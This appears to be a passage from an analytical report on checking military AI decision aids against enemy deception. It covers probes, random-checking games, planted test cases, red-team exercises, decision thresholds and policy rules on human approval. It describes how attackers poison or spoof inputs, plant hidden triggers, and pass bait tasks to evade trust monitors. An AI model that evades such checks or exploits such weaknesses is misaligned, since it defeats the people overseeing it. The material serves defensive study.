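A probe is an action that helps reveal the truth by provoking a response. Maurin describes one from the night of 5 January 2025, at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk. Ukrainian troops were due to occupy a trench at nearby Kotlyne the next day. The staff at the post didn't know whether the Russians had already taken it, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. On instructions, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help.

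Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and searching the trench. Maurin concluded that two Russian soldiers held the position, had learned of the call and come out to check it, apparently with a prisoner. Checking a suspicious report was sensible, but it revealed their presence.

The probe was useful because soldiers were much more likely to come out just after the call if Russians held the trench than if they didn't. If whoever held the trench came out to patrol once an hour at random, the chance of a patrol starting within two minutes of the call would be only about 3 percent. Suppose that Russian soldiers who heard about the call would come out 60 percent of the time, and that the command post initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that Russians held the trench. Seeing the figures come out would then raise that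 chance to about 95 percent. Seeing nobody would lower it only to 29 percent, because the soldiers might have missed the call or suspected a trick.

The evidence for this episode is Maurin's own account. Even if every detail is accurate, one success doesn't show how often such calls work. Probes also carry risks. The Russians could have learned from the call that the Ukrainians were interested in the trench and unsure who held it. An enemy who recognises a probe can also stage the expected response.

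At the river, the officer could test a group of suspected dummy tanks by flying a drone low over them. Suppose real crews would take cover, move or open fire 70 percent of the time, and the officer would see a similar reaction around dummies 5 percent of the time. If the officer initially considers real tanks and dummies equally likely, a reaction makes it 93 percent likely that the tanks are real. No reaction makes it only 76 percent likely that they are dummies, because a disciplined crew may stay still. The enemy could post a few soldiers beside the dummies to react, so the officer should look for a reaction that is harder to fake, such as the tanks driving away.

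To test a suspected informant, the headquarters could give him alone a harmless false detail, such as a plan to repair a particular ford. If enemy drones soon visit that ford, the informant has probably passed the detail on. Asking him questions that the headquarters can already answer is a weaker test. GARBO could have passed many such tests, because the British gave him true information to send.

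### Probing a sensor

Engineers can build probes into sensors that emit a signal and measure its return, such as radar, lidar and ultrasound. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues made the sensor change its signal at random moments. A genuine return changes accordingly. An attacker imitating the return must detect the change and then adjust, which no physical equipment can do instantly. If a radar briefly stops transmitting and still receives an echo after any genuine one would have faded, something else is transmitting. The researchers also weakened the signal at times so that an attacker would take longer to notice a change. They demonstrated the method on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on radio identification tags.

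The method cannot protect a camera or a satellite receiver, because they only receive signals. Shoukry and colleagues also assume that the object being measured is genuine. A foam drone with a Luneburg lens would pass the test, because it reflects every change in the radar signal just as an armed drone would.

A similar technique can expose an attacker who replays old recordings. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes dynamic watermarking, in which a controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands and checks that the sensor data reflect them. If a drone over the river makes ten small turns, each randomly left or right, an old video would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing the same sequence. The watermark would not reveal dummy tanks, because a live video of them would show the same turns as a live video of real tanks.

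### How often to check at random

Game theorists have studied random checking since the 1960s, first for arms control. Suppose that the headquarters loses c whenever it checks a prediction and D whenever it fails to expose an attack. A check exposes an attack, if there is one, with probability d. The opponent gains G from a successful attack and loses L if caught, for example because it can't use the same trick again.

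| | Opponent attacks | Opponent does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters checks | Headquarters loses c + (1 − d)D; opponent gets (1 − d)G − dL | Headquarters loses c; opponent gets 0 |
| Headquarters does not check | Headquarters loses D; opponent gets G | Both get 0 |

If the headquarters always checked, the opponent would stop attacking and the checks would be wasted. If it never checked, the opponent would always attack. The stable solution, called an equilibrium, is for both sides to act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Let q be the share of predictions that the headquarters checks. An attack then succeeds with probability 1 − qd, and the opponent is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when

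(1 − qd)G − qdL = 0, so q = G ÷ [d(G + L)]

Let p be the share of predictions that the opponent attacks. A check saves the headquarters pdD on average and costs c, so it is indifferent when

pdD = c, so p = c ÷ (dD)

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same formula for the checking rate. Its attack rate differs because its inspector collects a fine from each offender, whereas the headquarters gains nothing from the enemy's loss except the damage it avoids. The table shows results for c = 1 and D = 50.

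| Situation | G | L | d | Checking rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 83% | 2.2% |
| Opponent loses more if caught | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 56% | 2.2% |
| Less reliable check | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Unreliable check | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 100%, without deterring | 100% |
| Decisive attack | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 100%, without deterring | 100% |

With G = 3 and L = 1, no rate of checking deters the opponent if d is below 0.75. Even if the headquarters checks every prediction, an attack is worth 3(1 − d) − d, or 3 − 4d, to the opponent, which is positive. The equilibrium formulas no longer apply, and the opponent does best by always attacking. The headquarters still benefits from checking everything whenever dD exceeds c, because checking reduces the damage. In the last row, a check would have to catch about 97 percent of attacks to deter the opponent. Random checks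 may therefore discourage routine tampering but fail on the day of the offensive, when the opponent has the most to gain.

Raising the opponent's loss from 1 to 3 reduces how much the headquarters needs to check but leaves the attack rate unchanged. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call this the game's central paradox. Each side sets its rate to leave the other side indifferent, so that rate depends on the other side's gains and losses. A more reliable check lowers both the checking rate and the attack rate.

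The headquarters can reduce its losses by committing to a checking rate in advance and announcing it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) also finds that it increases the inspector's payoff. In the starting case, the headquarters loses an average of about 1.11 per prediction in equilibrium. If it commits to checking slightly more than 83 percent of predictions, a rational opponent stops attacking, and the average loss falls to about 0.83, all of it from the checks. The opponent has to believe the commitment, which is harder to achieve in a war than between parties to an arms treaty.

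These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Both sides know all five values and care only about their average result.
- The opponent can't tell which predictions the headquarters will check.
- A check is equally good at exposing every kind of attack and never raises a false alarm.
- The headquarters has enough staff to check at the required rate.

Real opponents may also learn by trial and error instead of calculating. When Ishikawa and Fontanari let players copy more successful players, the rates in very large populations kept cycling around the equilibrium. An enemy may then go quiet for a month only because it has reacted to recent checks, and a headquarters that responds by checking less would encourage new attacks.

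The officer should let a computer draw the cases to check, since people tend to fall into patterns. A fixed quota is also risky, because an enemy that sees drones return for a second look can count the checks. If it knows that the headquarters checks exactly eight of every ten predictions, it can wait until the eight checks are over.

The timing of checks also matters. Elfar and colleagues had operators compare a drone's camera view with the map, and modelled the timing of these checks as a game against an attacker who shifts the drone's course slightly at each step. In their example on a 10-by-10 grid, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack. Waiting longer before the first check reduced the guaranteed chance that the operator would judge the position correctly. They assumed that repeating a check does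 not change its chance of success, which may be wrong if an operator makes the same mistake twice.

### Test cases with known answers

The checking game requires a value for d, which the headquarters can estimate by planting cases whose answers it knows. It might set out dummy and real tanks on its own side of the river, photograph them with the usual drones and mix the pictures with ordinary work. This tests the whole chain, including the sensor, whereas adding edited files to the database would not test the sensor. The headquarters must be able to withdraw a planted case before anyone acts on it.

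Even if a check catches all 30 deceptions planted in a small test, its true miss rate could be almost 10 percent, because a check with that miss rate would catch all 30 about one time in 20. The test also covers only the kinds of deception that the testers planted, so it gives no assurance against a backdoor.

In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) simulated a surveillance team that uses planted cases to find compromised members. Ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI model classifies the pictures, and a human analyst helps when the model is uncertain. A command centre keeps a trust score for each member, which rises when the member's results match the others'. If the score falls below 0.3, the centre gives the member a "bait task" with a known answer. If the member fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the model or replaces the analyst.

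The researchers ran each of four versions of the team 100 times. At the highest attack rate, the team with no defences succeeded in less than 10 percent of its missions. For the team with bait tasks, the paper reports a success rate of about 80 percent in its abstract, 70 percent in its results and 60 percent in its conclusion. A more useful comparison is with a team that shared information and repaired suspect members without testing them first. At a moderate attack rate, with members at their most vulnerable, that team succeeded in about 60 percent of missions, and the team with bait tasks succeeded in more than 80 percent. In that setting, the team with bait tasks had operating costs about 50 percent higher than the team with no defences.

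This supports the claim that bait tasks help if compromised members fail them. The simulation can't show how often they would fail, because Wan and colleagues chose the attackers' success rates themselves and left adaptive attackers and physical tests to future work. A member that recognises a bait task could answer it correctly, which would reset its trust score to the maximum.

Their published formula for the trust score would also be slow to expose a selective attacker. The score starts at 1 and declines slightly with every task, even for an honest member. It falls below 0.3 after 23 tasks for a member that always disagrees with the others, after about 1,100 for one that disagrees in a tenth of its tasks, and after about 1,200 for one that never disagrees. The score therefore barely distinguishes the last two. The system is also meant to find compromised members, not staged scenes, so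 if a decoy fooled both the model and the analyst, their agreement would raise their trust scores.

### Exercises against a live team

An opposing team can look for weaknesses that the designers of a fixed test did not imagine, and can change its methods when the defenders respond. The exercise is informative only if the team has realistic limits on its equipment, time and knowledge of the aid. The team should also lose something when the defenders catch it, or it will attack far more often than an enemy with one valuable trick to protect. As in training, some days should have no attack.

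The average success rate can understate the danger, because a real enemy would repeat what worked. Suppose the team tries 20 different plans once each, and four of them send the reserve to the wrong crossing, for a success rate of 20 percent. If the team then repeats its best plan ten times and succeeds seven times, 70 percent is the better estimate of the risk from an enemy who discovers that plan. The time and resources the team needed to find the plan help the headquarters judge whether the enemy could find it too.

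An opposing team drawn from the headquarters' own army probably shares some of its assumptions, so it may never try a deception that depends on a belief everyone in that army holds. "The Concept" was a similarly shared belief that went largely unchallenged in Israeli intelligence before October 1973. Outsiders, or officers who have studied how this enemy has deceived others, are more likely to try such a deception.

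## Deciding when to act on the aid

Checks, probes and exercises can help the officer at the river estimate more accurately how often the aid is right. The officer still has to decide whether that estimate is high enough to justify moving the reserve, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The action threshold

Let p be the chance that the aid's prediction is right. If the officer follows it, a right move gains G and a wrong one loses L, both measured against leaving the reserve where it is. Following the aid is worthwhile on average when

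pG − (1 − p)L > 0, so p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose the reserve is waiting midway between the crossings. Sending it to the correct one gains 1, and sending it to the wrong one loses 4 because the enemy would cross almost unopposed. The threshold is then 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. The officer should follow the aid in the quiet months, when it is right 93 percent of the time, but not on the day of the offensive, when it is right 61 percent.

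The officer doesn't need to know exactly how often the enemy manipulates the inputs. Using the earlier figures, the aid's accuracy falls to 80 percent when the enemy manipulates about 18 percent of cases. The officer estimated a rate of 0 to 5 percent for an ordinary day, which is entirely below 18 percent, and 20 to 60 percent for a likely attack, which is entirely above it. Two officers who disagree about whether the rate is 30 or 50 percent should still make the same decision.

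The values of G and L matter just as much. If the reserve could drive back in time, the loss from a wrong move might be only 1.5. That would make the threshold 60 percent, and the officer would have just enough reason to follow the aid even on the day of the offensive. The headquarters should agree on these values before the aid makes a prediction, so that no one chooses them to defend it.

### When waiting is the worse mistake

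Leaving the reserve in the middle also has a cost if the enemy is about to cross. Call that cost W. The officer should follow the aid when

pG − (1 − p)L > −W, so p > (L − W) ÷ (G + L)

If the enemy will cross tonight and the reserve needs six hours to reach either crossing, waiting might lose 2. The threshold for following the aid then falls to a 40 percent chance that it is right. At 61 percent, following it loses 0.95 on average, which is better than losing 2 by waiting.

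The threshold drops below 50 percent when W exceeds (L − G) ÷ 2, or 1.5 in the example. Waiting is then never the best choice, because one of the two crossings always has at least a 50 percent chance of being the right one. The officer should send the reserve to whichever crossing is more likely on all the evidence, even if the aid predicts the other.

An enemy can exploit this by making delay look dangerous. A noisy bombardment might persuade the officer to act on evidence that would normally be too weak. The officer should therefore estimate W from how soon the enemy could physically cross and how long the reserve needs to move. Improving the roads from the reserve's position would also help, because both waiting and a wrong move would then be less harmful.

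### Rules to set in advance

The headquarters can work out a threshold for each kind of recommendation and list which kinds need a second source. The gains and losses below are illustrative.

| Recommendation | G | L | Threshold | Follow at 93%? | Follow at 61%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone for another look | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Move a patrol | 1 | 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Move the reserve | 1 | 4 | 80% | Yes | No |
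| Strike a building that may hold civilians | 1 | 50 | 98% | No | No |

A second source is useful only if it confirms right predictions much more often than wrong ones. Let k be the first of those rates divided by the second. After a confirmation, the officer can act if

k > (L ÷ G) × (1 − p) ÷ p

When the aid is right 61 percent of the time, moving the reserve is justified only if k exceeds about 2.6. A scout who confirms 90 percent of right predictions and 40 percent of wrong ones has a k of 90/40, or 2.25, which isn't enough. A scout who confirms the same share of right predictions but only 20 percent of wrong ones has a k of 4.5. In 1,000 such cases, that scout would confirm 549 right predictions and 78 wrong ones. Acting on them would gain 549 and lose 312, or 4 for each wrong one. The net gain is about 0.24 per case, so the scout's report is worth waiting for if the loss from the delay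 is smaller than that.

The rules should also name events that lower the level of reliance. These could include a disagreement between two channels, a failed test case or a confirmed decoy. Rising stakes should also lower it, because an enemy that saves its best method for the offensive will cause no earlier errors that staff could notice. For example, when bridging equipment gathers near the river, the headquarters could require a second source before moving the reserve but keep using the aid to direct drones.

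The officer fighting the battle needs quick answers and may be tempted to restore full reliance too early. Someone else should make that decision, after finding out what went wrong and testing the aid on cases with known answers. Fourteen correct answers in a row would be reasonable evidence that the aid is above the 80 percent threshold, at least for the kinds of manipulation tested, because an aid that is right only 80 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests a standard of "continuing trustworthiness" for AI, modelled on the rules that keep aircraft fit to fly after they enter service.

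Units may have to write many of these rules themselves. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers five draft procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine has not yet supplied them.

### Keeping the ability to work without the aid

A rule that tells crews to stop using the aid helps only if they can do the work without it. Balis and O'Neill expect AI to make headquarters smaller, and report that a British brigade used it to complete parts of its planning process ten times faster. But they argue that armed forces must keep structures that don't depend wholly on AI, with older procedures ready in case it fails or an opponent deliberately undermines trust in it.

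This limits how many staff the headquarters can give up. Suppose it needs six analysts to read the drone photographs by hand within two hours, but has kept only two. They would take six hours, which is as long as the reserve needs to reach a crossing. If the headquarters can't keep six analysts on duty, it could train staff from other sections to help.

Skills also fade without practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that repeated deference to AI may erode operators' ability to make complex assessments themselves. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend training and monitoring operators continuously, as air forces do with aircrew, and introducing AI in phases. They cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in which false sensor readings made flight-control software repeatedly push the nose down.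 The pilots struggled to regain control, and everyone on board died. The software wasn't AI and nobody attacked it, but the crashes show how dangerous a false input can be when a crew isn't ready to take over.

Regular exercises without the aid would preserve these skills and show how long each task takes by hand. The headquarters needs those times to estimate W.

### Making operators distrust a sound aid

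An opponent can also gain by persuading the officer to reject good advice. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, Thompson (2021) analysed this from the attacker's side. Operators can base their trust on evidence about the aid, such as how well it performs and whether it suits the task. Feelings and social expectations can also sway them, for example if an aid's human-like features make them uneasy. Those reactions don't depend on the aid's quality, so an opponent may be able to change them without tampering with the aid.

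Thompson calls distrust of a sound aid "unjustified mistrust". Users who distrust the aid spend time and resources looking for a fault that isn't there. They may delay using it or give its work back to people, who are slower. In one hypothetical case, an opponent shows a decoy aircraft to a satellite and then hides it. Once the AI has reported an aircraft, the opponent publicises evidence that the real one was in another country. If this happens several times, analysts might suspect that someone has compromised the AI.

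In that example the AI does mistake a decoy for an aircraft, so some loss of trust would be justified. The mistake does not justify believing that the AI's software is corrupt and that it will fail on ordinary pictures too. Thompson also notes that regularly seeing good results works against the deception, which suggests that the deception is easier when operators seldom learn whether the aid was right.

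The thesis is conceptual and includes no experiment, but a false report of an attack was enough to make Daly's participants reject unaltered advice. Distrust could also divide allies. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warn that coordination could suffer if commanders from some countries are more reluctant than others to use AI. An opponent might therefore disrupt coordination by convincing only one ally that a shared aid is unsafe.

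An officer can use the action threshold to decide how seriously to take a rumour. Suppose someone claims during the quiet months that the enemy has compromised the aid. The aid is right 93 percent of the time if the claim is false and 61 percent of the time if it is true. Its expected accuracy stays above the 80 percent threshold until the officer thinks the claim has about a 41 percent chance of being true. If the officer thinks the chance is lower than that, abandoning the aid would do more harm than following it.

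The source of the rumour matters too, because an enemy that has compromised the aid usually wants to keep this secret. Suppose the officer first puts the chance of a compromise at 10 percent, and thinks the enemy would spread such a rumour 30 percent of the time if the aid were sound but 5 percent of the time if it were compromised. A rumour that clearly comes from the enemy then lowers the chance of a compromise to about 2 percent. An enemy that expected this reasoning could publicise a real compromise, so the headquarters should still test the aid. A warning from its own security team, based on a technical inspection, would deserve much more weight.

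False alarms create a similar problem for the rules on when to rely less on the aid. If one disagreement between channels shut the aid down for a week, the enemy could disable it by sending a single false navigation signal. A better rule would immediately require a second source for the most important decisions, then require a test of the aid within hours.

Crews may need to see such a test before they trust the aid again. Balis and O'Neill describe how French parachute regiments lost confidence when machines began packing their parachutes. The army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a machine-packed parachute chosen at random, so that the supervisor couldn't prepare a safe one in advance. The headquarters could likewise let crews draw the test photographs from a large set.

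### What official and independent bodies ask for

American rules on autonomous weapons don't cover many decision aids. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapon systems to be tested realistically and designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording deliberately stops short of requiring a human in the loop, according to War on the Rocks. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that this leaves out aids that analyse intelligence or recommend targets.

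A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, covers AI for national security more broadly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists "robust, steerable, controllable" systems among its aims. The memorandum requires tests of security and reliability and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the weapons directive, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed what it should change. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had raised concern that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit human judgment.

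General requirements like "robust" don't tell testers which manipulations to try, and someone has to enforce them. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposed repository of system failures and near misses. These records could give headquarters a minimum estimate of how often opponents manipulate inputs.

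In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, Rosen and Anderson-Samways name spoofed sensor data, poisoned training data and hidden triggers as threats to decision aids. They call for research on defences and for purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation. They also want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully. Finally, they propose that aids record their reasoning in readable form. This could reveal a hidden instruction or a strange inference, but an aid that reasons correctly from a false position will still produce a sensible record.

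NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing the security and robustness of AI throughout its life and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, gives much more technical detail. It classifies attacks such as poisoning, adversarial examples and prompt injection, and discusses the limits of the defences. Its guidance is voluntary, and because it concerns attacks on models, it offers little help with decoys that would also fool a person, such as an inflatable tank.

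In November 2026, after the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

| Rule or proposal | Covers decision aids? | Manipulated inputs | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
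| Department of Defense directive | Not if separate from a weapon | Realistic testing of weapons | Appropriate human judgment over force |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Security and reliability testing | Controllable systems, clear accountability |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Yes | Defences and purchasing standards | Review of every AI-generated target |
| Balis and O’Neill | Yes | Warning about injected data, fallback procedures | Commanders able to challenge the AI |
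| NATO principles | Yes | Security and robustness testing | Human responsibility, ability to switch off |
| NIST guidance | Yes, their models | Detailed list of attacks and defences | No approval rule |
| Reported US–China understanding | Apparently | Nothing reported | Human involvement |

A headquarters buying an aid could turn the general wording into specific contract terms. For example, the contract might require the supplier to report the aid's accuracy under a false navigation signal and to show the original image beside each label.

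### Is human approval a safeguard?

Supporters of human approval argue that people should remain responsible for lethal decisions and can notice things that software misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to write human control of such decisions into law. Responsibility is a strong reason to require human approval even if it catches few deceptions, but it isn't evidence that approvers can recognise deception.

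In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger propose a system that would warn NATO of disinformation campaigns. They note that an opponent could trigger false alerts with decoy campaigns, and argue on security grounds for a human operator, who could supply context the software lacks and keep it from responding automatically. The system is only a concept, so the argument has not been tested with real operators.

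Critics doubt that the operator will have enough time or independent information. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a decision aid shapes the choice before the person sees it. Balis and O'Neill reject the idea that more human oversight of the technology will prevent its accidental or deliberate misuse.

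The dispute arises partly because the two sides have different attacks in mind. If a painted pattern makes software label a tank as a truck, a person who sees the photograph will probably recognise the tank. Approval is a useful safeguard against this attack if the aid shows the photograph. A good dummy or a shift in the drone's coordinates will also mislead the person, so approval has a k of about 1 and leaves the aid's accuracy at 61 percent. Approval may make matters worse if others treat the officer's signature as a second source.

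Giving the officer a scout's report or a camera view to compare with a map can raise k, but the officer also needs time to make the comparison. Suppose an aid proposes 200 targets a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours of work a day, more than eight officers could do in eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with two officers would have to review fewer targets or accept hurried approvals.

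The headquarters can use planted test cases to measure k for its own officers. It should test dummies, false positions and painted patterns separately, because officers who score well on one may score poorly on the others. If officers approve almost as many wrong predictions as right ones, the headquarters should treat their approval only as a record of who is responsible and get its second source elsewhere.
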